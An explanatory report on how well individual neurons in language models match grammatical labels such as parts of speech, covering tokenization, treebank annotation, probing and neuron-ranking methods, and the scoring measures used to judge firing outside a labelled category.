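# Linguistic labels and individual neurons in language models: how well they match and how to measure it

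## Neurons, word categories and probes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers for every piece of text, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers should represent. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to interpret some of them using grammatical categories. They take sentences in which every word is already labelled, for example as "noun" or "verb", run them through the model, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the model's internal numbers. Sometimes a single unit of the network, called a neuron, is enough to predict well which words are verbs, and researchers then call it a "verb neuron". However, good predictions do not prove that the neuron fires on verbs and nothing else.

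To answer the question, we have to specify both the neuron and the set of verbs precisely, which is harder than it sounds in each case.

### From text to one number per token

A language model receives text as tokens, which are strings from a fixed list. The usual way to make the list, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters (in practice, bytes) and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the length of the finished list at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. With a list that long, most English words have their own token, and rarer words are split into several. Capitalization can also change how a word is split. GPT-4o's tokenizer treats "anyhow" after a space as one token, but splits "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence into "Any" and "how".

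The models discussed here are transformers, which keep one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer uses these vectors to compute an update, then adds it to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, also called feed-forward blocks, work on each token separately. They hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Because attention has already mixed the context into the vector, an MLP block can still treat "drink" in "a drink" differently from "drink" in "to drink".

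A neuron is one unit of an MLP block. Write $x$ for the vector that enters the block at some token. Neuron $i$ has a list of weights $w_i$ and a single number $b_i$, its bias, both of which it acquires in training. Its activation on that token is

$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

To compute its activation, the neuron multiplies each number in $x$ by the matching weight, adds up the products, adds the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve $\sigma$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The block then multiplies the activation by the neuron's output vector and adds the result to the residual stream.

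A made-up neuron has two inputs, with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and a bias of −1. For a token with inputs $x = (2, -1)$, the weighted sum plus the bias is 1.5, and GELU, the activation function in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, turns this into about 1.4. For a token with $x = (-1, 1)$, the sum is −2 and the activation is about −0.05. A neuron fires when its activation exceeds a threshold chosen by the researcher, so with a threshold of 0.5 this one fires only on the first token. A different threshold can change which tokens it fires on.

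Many current models use a slightly more elaborate unit. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) describes the design called SwiGLU as common in text-generating models, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) lists Llama and OLMo among its users, with Gemma on a close variant. Each neuron has two lists of weights here, and its activation is a product:

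$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Swish is another curve shaped much like GELU. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) takes this product as the neuron's activation, which keeps the convention of one number per token. Unlike a neuron without a gate, a gated neuron can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, because the second factor can be negative when the gate's value is large. Counting only activations above a positive threshold therefore misses the large negative ones.

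*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses why a single neuron might mean something by itself, starting with a case where single numbers do not. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to all the vectors that represent words at a model's input, and apply its inverse to the weights that come next, the two cancel out. The model behaves exactly as before even though the individual numbers in the vectors have changed, so there was nothing special about the original numbers.

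An elementwise nonlinearity, a function like $\sigma$ that acts on each number separately, prevents this manoeuvre. ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neurons' axes are special because the function acts along them, and Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It makes a meaningful property of the text more likely to line up with a single neuron, but they found that such properties often do not.

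*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" more broadly, for any single dimension of the output of any component. By that definition, one layer of BERT base (2018) has 768 neurons, and one attention head has 64. Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word for directions in a privileged basis, and in this report it means a unit of an MLP block. The argument from the nonlinearity does not apply to dimensions of the residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues see no reason, apart from quirks of training, for single dimensions there to be meaningful. A result about the 768 "neurons" of a BERT layer may therefore not hold for MLP neurons.

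### Where the labels come from

The labels come from treebanks, collections of text in which annotators have marked the grammar of every sentence. Universal Dependencies (UD), an open project that began in 2014, is a widely used family of treebanks that applies one scheme to many languages. Its November 2025 release has 339 treebanks in 186 languages (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*), and its May 2026 release has about 38 million words (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*).

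Each word in UD has a part-of-speech tag from a closed list of 17. It may also have morphological features, written as pairs such as Voice=Pass for a passive form. And a dependency relation, from a list of 37 types, ties it to another word of the sentence, except for one word at the root. Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Dependencies v2*, give this example:

| Word | Tag | Relation |
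|---|---|---|
| The | DET (determiner) | determiner of "dog" |
| dog | NOUN | passive subject of "chased" |
| was | AUX (auxiliary) | passive auxiliary of "chased" |
| chased | VERB | root of the sentence |
| by | ADP (preposition) | case marker of "cat" |
| the | DET | determiner of "cat" |
| cat | NOUN | oblique modifier of "chased" |

A researcher who wants a set of passive verbs can choose from several of these labels, which pick out different words. For GUM, an English treebank, Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* show 3,657 verbs marked Voice=Pass but only 1,908 passive auxiliaries attached to verbs. At least 1,749 passive verbs therefore have no auxiliary of their own, such as "written" in "a letter written by hand". If a neuron doesn't activate on "written", that counts as a miss under the Voice label but not under the auxiliary label. The labels can also apply differently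 across languages. In the Czech version of the dog sentence, UD tags the passive participle as an adjective.

Parts of speech group words more by how they behave grammatically than by what they mean. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines them by a word's grammatical relations to its neighbours and by the endings it takes. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) points out that "destruction" is a noun because it behaves like one, even though it names an action.

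Some of these classes are open, meaning speakers keep adding members ("iPhone", "to fax"), and others are closed, with a nearly fixed membership. The Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* page lists nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections as open. Prepositions, auxiliaries, determiners, pronouns, numerals, particles and both kinds of conjunction are closed, and three further tags cover punctuation, symbols and everything else. A neuron could cover most uses of English articles by responding to "the", "a" and "an". But GUM has 4,479 distinct verb forms, making up 11% of its running words, and a neuron that responds to a few dozen common ones could look a lot like a verb neuron while missing nearly all of the forms.

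Some words also change class depending on context. "Drink" is a noun in "a cold drink" and a verb in "they drink tea". In GUM, "use" is a verb 331 times and a noun 94 times. Jurafsky and Martin report that in two English corpora, only 14 to 15% of distinct words take more than one tag, but these words make up 55 to 67% of running text. Those figures are based on a finer set of 45 tags, which separates, for instance, the past tense from the past participle.

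Levshina (2023) describes tagging a corpus as classifying each word by the role it plays in its context. The guidelines in Universal Dependencies' *Morphology* give context less weight, and annotators go mainly by a word's expected behaviour, as a dictionary would record it. "Butter" in "you should butter your bread" is tagged as a verb because it takes verb endings ("buttered"). But "healthy" in "the healthy" stays an adjective even though it stands where a noun would, and "precede" stays a verb in "he pronounced 'precede' in a funny way". A neuron that fired on any word in a noun's place would fire on this "healthy", which would count as an error when the neuron is compared with the NOUN tag.

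Auxiliaries cause the same kind of problem on a much larger scale. The VERB tag covers only main verbs, and Universal Dependencies tags words like "was" in the dog sentence separately as AUX. In GUM, the form "have" is tagged VERB 634 times and AUX 502 times. Many people would call both uses verbs, so a neuron that fires on both doesn't match the VERB tag but still fits the meaning of "verb" taught in school.

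Annotators read the whole sentence before labeling a word, but GPT-type models process text from left to right, so the vector at a token does not depend on later words. For example, "drink" is a verb in "I saw her drink it" and a noun in "I saw her drink spill". The two sentences are identical up to and including "drink", so every neuron has the same activation on that word in both, and no neuron in such a model could match both labels. BERT does not have this problem because it processes the words on both sides.

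Researchers usually use an automatic tagger to label text outside the treebanks. Jurafsky and Martin put the accuracy of good taggers at about 97%, which is also roughly human performance on English. Some of a neuron's apparent errors will therefore be tagging errors.

Finally, linguistic labels apply to words, but models produce activations for tokens, which don't always line up with words. Universal Dependencies' *Tokenization and Word Segmentation* rules split contractions, so Spanish "dámelo" ("give it to me") counts as three words. GPT-4o's tokenizer doesn't follow these rules and keeps the frequent "she's" as a single token, which contains both a pronoun and a verb or auxiliary. It also splits the Spanish word "hondo" ("deep") into "h" and "ondo", so one label corresponds to two activations. Researchers can give the label to every piece, keep only the last piece, or take the average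 or maximum over the pieces. A neuron that fires only once the word is complete will appear to match the label better under some of these choices than others.

### Probes

A probe predicts labels from activations. For every token in the data, the researcher has the activations $a_1, a_2, \dots$ of the neurons in some layer and a label, say 1 for verbs and 0 for everything else. A linear probe computes a weighted sum $c + v_1 a_1 + v_2 a_2 + \dots$ and predicts "verb" when the sum is above zero. Training adjusts the weights $v_i$ and the constant $c$ to fit the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on tokens that were not used in training. A probe that may use only one neuron is a cut-off on that neuron's activation, and researchers have several methods for choosing the neuron. Researchers can only probe for categories that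 somebody has already labelled, a limit that Sajjad and colleagues stress. The neuron that best separates verbs from other words may still fire on many other words, so researchers also measure precision (the share of its firings that fall on verbs) and recall (the share of verbs on which it fires).

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and latents

A neuron can fire outside its label because it is polysemantic, meaning that it fires on several unrelated kinds of input. A hypothetical example is a neuron that fires on verbs, closing brackets and the names of rivers. A monosemantic neuron responds to a single feature, which Gurnee and colleagues define as a property of the input that most people would recognise. They acknowledge that the distinction is blurry, since it depends on what counts as a single feature. For example, a neuron that fires on main verbs and auxiliaries would be polysemantic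 only on a very strict reading.

Superposition is the leading explanation of why polysemantic neurons exist. A model may have more features to store than it has neurons, and it can fit them in by giving each feature a direction spread over several shared neurons. For example, three features can lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give −0.5, which ReLU cuts to zero, so no information is lost. When two are present at once, each reads only 0.5. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and it stays small as long as the features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Two features don't need to share two neurons,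 but if the features lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons will respond to both features.

If features are directions spread over many neurons, it makes sense to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each vector of activations as a combination of a few active units out of a large stock, often many times the number of neurons, and these units are called latents. The training balances two aims, to rebuild the original activations accurately and to keep few latents active at a time:

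$$\text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

Here $a$ is the vector of activations, $\hat{a}$ the rebuilt version, $f_j \geq 0$ the activation of latent $j$, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty on latent activity; some versions drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents instead. A latent gives one number per token, as a neuron does, so researchers can compare it with the same treebank labels. The loss does not refer to grammar, so a latent that fires on all verbs and only on verbs will appear only if it helps rebuild the activations with little latent activity.

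## How a probe assigns a linguistic label to neurons

To find a "verb neuron", researchers match the model's tokens to labelled words and train a probe on the activations. They then rank the neurons, usually by their weights in the probe, and keep the top ones. The choices made at each step affect which neurons get the label.

### From labelled text to a ranking

When a word consists of several tokens, *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) uses the activation on the last token. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) averages the activations over all the tokens.

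The researcher also has to choose the negative examples, the words that don't have the label. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the data contain only people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political, including "The Democratic Party", will look like a politician neuron. If the negative examples are random tokens, few will refer to people, so a neuron that responds to any person will score well. For grammatical features such as verb tense, they took the negative examples only from other verbs. The training data for a past-tense probe then contain no nouns or prepositions, so a neuron that also fires on those is not ranked lower for it.

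The usual probe is a logistic regression. As before, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $v_i$ its weight in the probe and $c$ a constant. The probe turns the weighted sum into a probability that the token is a verb:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c + \sum_i v_i a_i)}}$$

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t} \log P(\text{correct label of token } t) + \lambda_1 \sum_i |v_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i v_i^2$$

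The first term is the logistic loss. A token adds 0.05 to this loss if the probe gave the correct label a probability of 0.95, and 3.0 if that probability was only 0.05. The other two terms penalise large weights, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly. Statisticians call this combination of penalties the elastic net. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) used it to rank neurons in a method called linguistic correlation analysis.

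The two penalties favour different solutions. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 on every verb, neuron B has 0.9, both are at zero on all other words, and the probe needs a combined contribution of 1 from them. The penalty on absolute values (L1) is smallest when A gets a weight of 1 and B gets 0. The penalty on squares (L2) is smallest when A gets about 0.55 and B about 0.50. L1 therefore selects a few neurons and sets the other weights to exactly zero, even if some of those neurons are nearly as good, while L2 spreads the weight over groups of neurons that carry the same information. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* combines the two penalties on the hypothesis that some properties are encoded in individual neurons and others in groups.

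Durrani and colleagues treat each dimension of a layer's output as a neuron, and rank neurons by the absolute size of their weights in the probe for each tag. They then retrain the probe on the top neurons alone, adding 1% of the network's neurons at a time, until its accuracy is within half a percentage point of a probe that uses all of them. For part-of-speech tags in BERT, 400 of the 9,984 neurons (768 in each of 13 layers) were enough, with an accuracy of 95.9% compared with 96.0% for the full set. Some tags, such as those for verbs, needed many more neurons than others, such as those for interjections.

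In another test, Durrani and colleagues set 80% of the activations to zero without retraining the probe. The probe scored 90.2% with the top 20% of neurons, 28.5% with a random 20% and 16.9% with the bottom 20%. These gaps are weaker evidence for the ranking than they appear, because $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ had been chosen partly to make the gap between the top and bottom 20% as large as possible. Training had also fitted the weights on the random neurons to work together with neurons that were now missing. Arps and colleagues retrained the probe for each subset, on a task called chunking, which marks where phrases like "the old dog" begin and end. In RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, the probe then scored almost the same with the top, random and bottom neurons.

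### Why a large weight can mislead

A neuron's weight in a joint probe reflects what it contributes alongside all the other neurons, which can be very different from what it contributes alone. For example, neuron A's activation might be 1 higher on verbs than on nouns, but also 3 higher inside quotations, while neuron B responds only to quotations.

| Token | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb in plain text | 1 | 0 | 1 |
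| Verb in a quotation | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Noun in plain text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noun in a quotation | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A cut-off on A alone classifies at most three of the four tokens correctly, because A is higher on the quoted noun than on the plain verb. Subtracting B from A removes the effect of the quotation, and the difference separates verbs from nouns perfectly. A probe does this by giving A and B equal and opposite weights, so a ranking by absolute weight puts B level with A. But B has the same activations on verbs as on nouns, so it would be wrong to call it a verb neuron.

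The example is adapted from a paper on classifiers trained on brain recordings, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In another of the paper's examples, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the uninformative one 0.04, while the best combination of the two reaches 0.92. The paper also gives a correction for linear classifiers, which amounts to measuring each channel's covariance with the classifier's output. In the table above, A has a covariance of 0.25 with the output A − B, and B has a covariance of 0, so the correction identifies the right neuron.

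A useful neuron can also get no weight. The neuron with an activation of 0.9 on every verb separates verbs perfectly by itself, but the probe gives it no weight under L1 because a slightly stronger neuron is available. Weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If we divide a neuron's activations by ten, the probe needs ten times the weight to get the same effect, so weights are comparable only if the researcher has first rescaled all neurons to the same spread.

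### Ranking neurons singly or in small sets

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, propose a ranking that needs no probe, which they call Probeless. For two labels, it takes the difference between a neuron's average activation on one and its average on the other:

$$r_i = \left|\, \text{mean}_{\text{verbs}}(a_i) - \text{mean}_{\text{others}}(a_i) \,\right|$$

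With more than two labels, it adds up the differences for all pairs. In the table above, A scores 1 and B scores 0, as they should. The method is fast and treats each neuron separately, but it relies on averages. A neuron with an activation of 10 on a tenth of verbs and 0 everywhere else gets the same score as one with an activation of 1 on every verb and 0 elsewhere. The score also doesn't account for how much a neuron's activation varies within each label, so a neuron with large, inconsistent activations can outrank one with small, consistent ones.

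Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) fit a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the activations for each label. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label for a new token. We can get the Gaussian for any subset of neurons by ignoring the other dimensions, so testing a subset doesn't require retraining. Their method picks the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the result until none are left. This greedy search can miss neurons that work well only in combination.

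The Gaussian probe also assumes that activations follow a bell curve, but some dimensions of BERT's layer outputs do not follow one. MLP neurons probably fit the assumption even less well, because so many of their activations are close to zero, where Gurnee and colleagues mention an enormous spike.

Gurnee and colleagues limit the number of neurons instead. Their k-sparse probe gives nonzero weights to at most $k$ neurons, and they vary $k$ from 256 down to 1. At $k = 1$, the probe has no second neuron to cancel noise. For larger $k$, the best set is hard to find. A layer of the largest model they studied has 16,384 neurons, which can form about 134 million pairs and about $10^{29}$ sets of eight.

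They studied seven Pythia models, GPT-type models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters released by the research group EleutherAI. They probed for over 100 features, each framed as a yes-or-no question. The features included 16 parts of speech, 29 dependency relations and 22 morphological features, all from the same 281,000 tokens of labelled English. Other features included programming languages, compound words such as "social security", and the occupations of people named in the text.

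To compare ways of choosing neurons, they used the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so it is high only when both are high. These are averages over all models and features, using the best layer for each:

| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
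| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a probe with an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces our uncertainty about the label. Optimal sparse search uses a solver that can prove no other set of $k$ neurons would do better. For a single neuron, neither improves on a difference of means. With eight neurons, the two methods that consider neurons jointly perform slightly better.

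However, Gurnee and colleagues ran all the methods on a list already narrowed by the difference of means. For each feature and layer, they first kept the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference. For the optimal search, they kept only 50 and stopped the search after a minute. A neuron like B in the example, with no difference at all, would probably not have made the list, and "optimal" refers to the best choice among 50 neurons out of thousands.

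The score for random neurons also needs careful interpretation. About one in five examples in the part-of-speech data is positive, so a probe that labeled every example positive would have an F1 of 0.33. Random neurons scored much higher, but they probably also came from the narrowed list, and their score is the best from up to 32 layers.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the positive examples as much total weight in training as the more numerous negative ones. Each missed verb therefore counts more than each false alarm, so the probe's cut-off is lower. This raises recall and lowers precision.

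For parts of speech, the number of neurons a probe needed changed little with model size. Even in the largest model, the single neurons the method found for "verb" and "passive verb" did not exactly match either category. A sparse probe can also overlook neurons that duplicate those it has already chosen, so the neuron it returns may be one of several. The same methods work on SAE latents.

### Memorised words

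A probe with thousands of weights can do well by memorising words. "The" is always a determiner, so a probe that can recognise "the" from the activations will label it correctly even if no neuron responds to determiners in general. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure this memorisation. In a control task, each distinct word has a random label that never changes, so "the" might always be a 7 and "dog" always a 3. The labels are about as frequent as the real tags but have no linguistic content, so the probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

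Durrani and colleagues' part-of-speech probe for BERT had a selectivity of 14.5 points when it used all 9,984 neurons. It got 96.0% of the real labels right, and therefore about 82% of the random ones. Using only the top 400 neurons raised selectivity to 31.7 points at almost the same accuracy, but the probe still got about 64% of the random labels right.

The probe is unlikely to memorise labels when $k = 1$, since a single cut-off can't store thousands of arbitrary ones. But even if selectivity is high, the neuron itself could still respond only to some common verbs.

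### Good probes and good rankings

When a probe does well with the top neurons of a ranking, the reason may be the probe rather than the ranking. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov used the outputs of three layers of multilingual BERT, again with 768 dimensions each, and 13 attributes such as number, gender and part of speech in nine languages. Not every language has every attribute, so there were 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, they trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on neurons from seven rankings: the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings, the reverse of each, and a random one.

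If the scores depended mainly on the ranking, then with either probe, all three proper rankings would beat the random one, and the random one would beat all three reversed ones. This happened in almost half of the 156 combinations. In another group, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. In the rest, the Gaussian probe fitted the data so poorly that it did worse than the linear probe even when the linear probe had the worse neurons.

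The Gaussian probe also had the lower selectivity. Most of the part-of-speech combinations fell into the group where it did surprisingly well, which Antverg and Belinkov attribute to memorisation of function words such as pronouns and determiners. But the Gaussian probe ranked neurons better when only a few were allowed, since the linear probe was then more accurate with the Gaussian probe's top neurons than with its own.

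The rankings contain real information. With the probe held fixed, a ranking usually beat its reverse, and the random ranking fell in between. In the Probeless rankings for grammatical number, the top 100 neurons for Spanish and the top 100 for French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance.

### Encoded and used information

A probe can only show that the activations contain information about a label, and the model may not use that information. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether it does by changing the activations of top-ranked neurons and checking which word the model then predicted. Setting the activations to zero had little effect. In layer 2, they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 neurons without changing the output.

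They then moved the activations towards those of another label. To turn a masculine word into a feminine one, for instance, they added a multiple of the difference between the average feminine and the average masculine activation. A change succeeded if the model predicted another form of the same word with a different value for the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes" in a test of tense. For Spanish gender, moving the activations of 50 neurons in layer 2 succeeded in 37% of cases and made the prediction wrong in 49%. Setting the same 50 to zero succeeded in none and made the prediction wrong in 1%.

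Probeless usually did best in these tests, although it had usually done worse than the other two rankings in the probing tests. For Spanish number in layer 12, its neurons gave a success rate of 40%, compared with 23% for the linear ranking and 16% for the Gaussian one. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same, and that Probeless is better at finding neurons that the model uses.

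However, the test favours Probeless, which ranks neurons by the difference between their two averages. The test moves each neuron by a distance proportional to this same difference, so Probeless's top neurons move furthest, with the highest-ranked neuron moving by eight times the difference. Researchers can also choose neurons directly by their estimated effect on the model's output, a method called attribution that has since been used on Llama 3.

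### How far the methods agree

Nobody has a list of true verb neurons to check a ranking against, so Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six methods with each other in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. The methods were Probeless, the Gaussian probe, linear probes with an elastic-net, L1 or L2 penalty, and intersection over union. The last of these divides the number of tokens that both have the label and make the neuron fire by the number that meet at least one of these conditions. For each part of speech, they took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 of the 768 dimensions in each of three BERT layers and measured how much its list overlapped with the others', again as intersection over union.

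| Method | Average overlap with the other methods |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.27 |
| Elastic net | 0.26 |
| L1 | 0.24 |
| L2 | 0.18 |
| Intersection over union | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 0.09 |
| Random choice | 0.02 |

Two lists of 50 neurons with an overlap of 0.27 share about 21 neurons. The abstract reports that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but only the closest pairs do, such as Probeless and elastic net at up to 66%. Some agreement is unsurprising, since the elastic-net and L1 probes differ by a single term in the loss. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that several similar methods could outvote a different one that is correct.

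Intersection over union mostly selects different neurons from the other five scores, which is the most interesting result for judging whether a neuron matches its label. It is the only one of the six that directly counts when a neuron fires outside the category and when it fails to fire within it. That may explain the difference, but Fan and colleagues suggest that the score may instead pick neurons that often exceed the threshold whatever the word.

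Randomly chosen neurons did surprisingly well as input to a probe. Fan and colleagues trained probes to separate words of each part of speech from an equal number of other words, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes reached 81% with 30 random neurons and 92% with 100. With the same numbers of neurons chosen by the L2 probe, they reached 95% and 98%.

Random neurons can do this if many of them carry a little information about the label. Suppose that each neuron's average activation differs between verbs and other words by half a standard deviation, that activations follow a bell curve, and that the neurons vary independently. One neuron then classifies 60% of words correctly. If we add up the activations of 16 neurons, the difference grows 16-fold but the standard deviation only fourfold, so the averages are two standard deviations apart and accuracy rises to 84%. Real neurons are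 not independent, which reduces the gain, but a set of them can still classify well even if none could reasonably be called a verb neuron.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six newer models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their label applies to whole sentences. They trained probes on the layer outputs at the last token to distinguish about 50,000 newspaper and book sentences from copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They then tested the probes on pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".

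An L1 penalty reduced the number of dimensions to between 0.5% and 0.01% of the total, or about ten at the smallest. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained probes on 30 random sets of each size. The random sets also carried a usable signal, but the selected sets did better, especially when the sets were small. The choice of neurons matters most when there are few of them, so the score of a single-neuron probe is much better evidence about that neuron than the score of a probe trained on a large set.

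## How to measure firing outside the labelled category

After using a probe to find a neuron, a researcher can check whether each token in a text has the label and whether the neuron fires on it. Most of the usual measures of how well a neuron matches a category can be calculated from the counts of the four possible outcomes. These measures can give very different results for the same neuron, and some barely change when half of the neuron's firings are on tokens without the label.

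### From counts to scores

In an invented example, a sample of ordinary text has 100,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are passive verbs. A neuron fires on 950 of the passive verbs and on 1,980 (2%) of the other tokens.

| | Passive verb | Other token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 950 (true positives, TP) | 1,980 (false positives, FP) | 2,930 |
| Neuron is silent | 50 (false negatives, FN) | 97,020 (true negatives, TN) | 97,070 |
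| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision and recall follow directly from these counts, as does the false-positive rate, which is the share of other tokens on which the neuron fires:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Here precision is only 32%, so about two thirds of the neuron's firings fall on something other than a passive verb. The 95% recall and 2% false-positive rate alone would suggest a good match.

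F1 and intersection over union (IoU), which the previous section introduced, each combine both kinds of error. In terms of the counts, they are

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

The neuron has an F1 of 0.48 and an IoU of 0.32. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that F1 always rises when IoU does, so the two rank neurons in the same order. Unlike accuracy, neither counts true negatives. The neuron's accuracy in this example is 98%, but a neuron that never fired would have an accuracy of 99%.

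AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't need a firing threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passive verb has a higher activation than a randomly chosen other token, with ties counting as half. Correlation also uses the activations directly. If $a_t$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $y_t$ is 1 for passive verbs and 0 for other tokens, and a bar marks an average, then

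$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}$$

If the neuron's activation were 1 whenever it fired and 0 otherwise, its AUROC would be 0.97 and its correlation 0.55.

Some papers use "precision" and "recall" the other way round. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests descriptions such as "days of the week" as predictions of when a neuron will fire. Its precision is the share of strings fitting the description on which the neuron fires, so its reported precision of 0.64 is a recall in the terms used here. Oikarinen and colleagues use the words in the same way. Swapping the roles of the description and the neuron's firing doesn't affect F1, IoU or correlation, but it does affect AUROC. Oikarinen and colleagues call the version defined above "Inverse AUC". The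 figures below follow the definitions in this section.

### Rare categories and balanced samples

Researchers often test a neuron on a sample with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If we take all 1,000 passive verbs and a random 1,000 of the other tokens, the neuron still fires on 950 of the passive verbs, but on only about 20 of the others. Nothing about the neuron has changed, yet several of its scores have:

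| Measure | All 100,000 tokens | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Correlation | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC stay the same because each compares shares within the labelled and unlabelled tokens. Precision also depends on how common the category is. If $\pi$ is the category's share of all tokens, $R$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

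$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}$$

When $\pi$ is 1%, a false-positive rate of 2% produces twice as many false alarms as hits. In a text with twice as many passive verbs, the same neuron would have a precision of 49%. On a sample that is 20% positive, like the linguistic data of Gurnee and colleagues, its precision would be 92% and its F1 would be 0.94.

A researcher can also use the formula to estimate precision in ordinary text from a balanced sample, but the estimate can be rough. With 20 firings among 1,000 negative examples, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 3.1%, which would put the precision in ordinary text between 24% and 44%. To narrow this range, we need many more negative examples than positive ones.

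Gurnee and colleagues found an example of this problem when they probed for the titles of scientific papers. One neuron separated title tokens from other tokens with an F1 above 0.95. But paper titles made up less than half of its firings, and section titles made up the rest. Section titles are so rare among a paper's tokens that a random sample of negative examples contains few of them, so a neuron can fire on them regularly without its false-positive rate rising much. A label covering both kinds of title would have described this neuron better.

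### Which negative examples to use

Gurnee and colleagues compared grammatical features of verbs only with other verbs. To see how much this can change a score, suppose that 10,000 of the 99,000 other tokens in the invented example are also verbs, and that the neuron fires on 300 of them. On verbs alone, its precision is 950 out of 1,250, or 76%. This calculation leaves out the remaining 1,680 false alarms, on nouns, prepositions and so on. The 76% is a legitimate measure of how well the neuron separates passive verbs from other verbs, but it doesn't show what the neuron does in running text.

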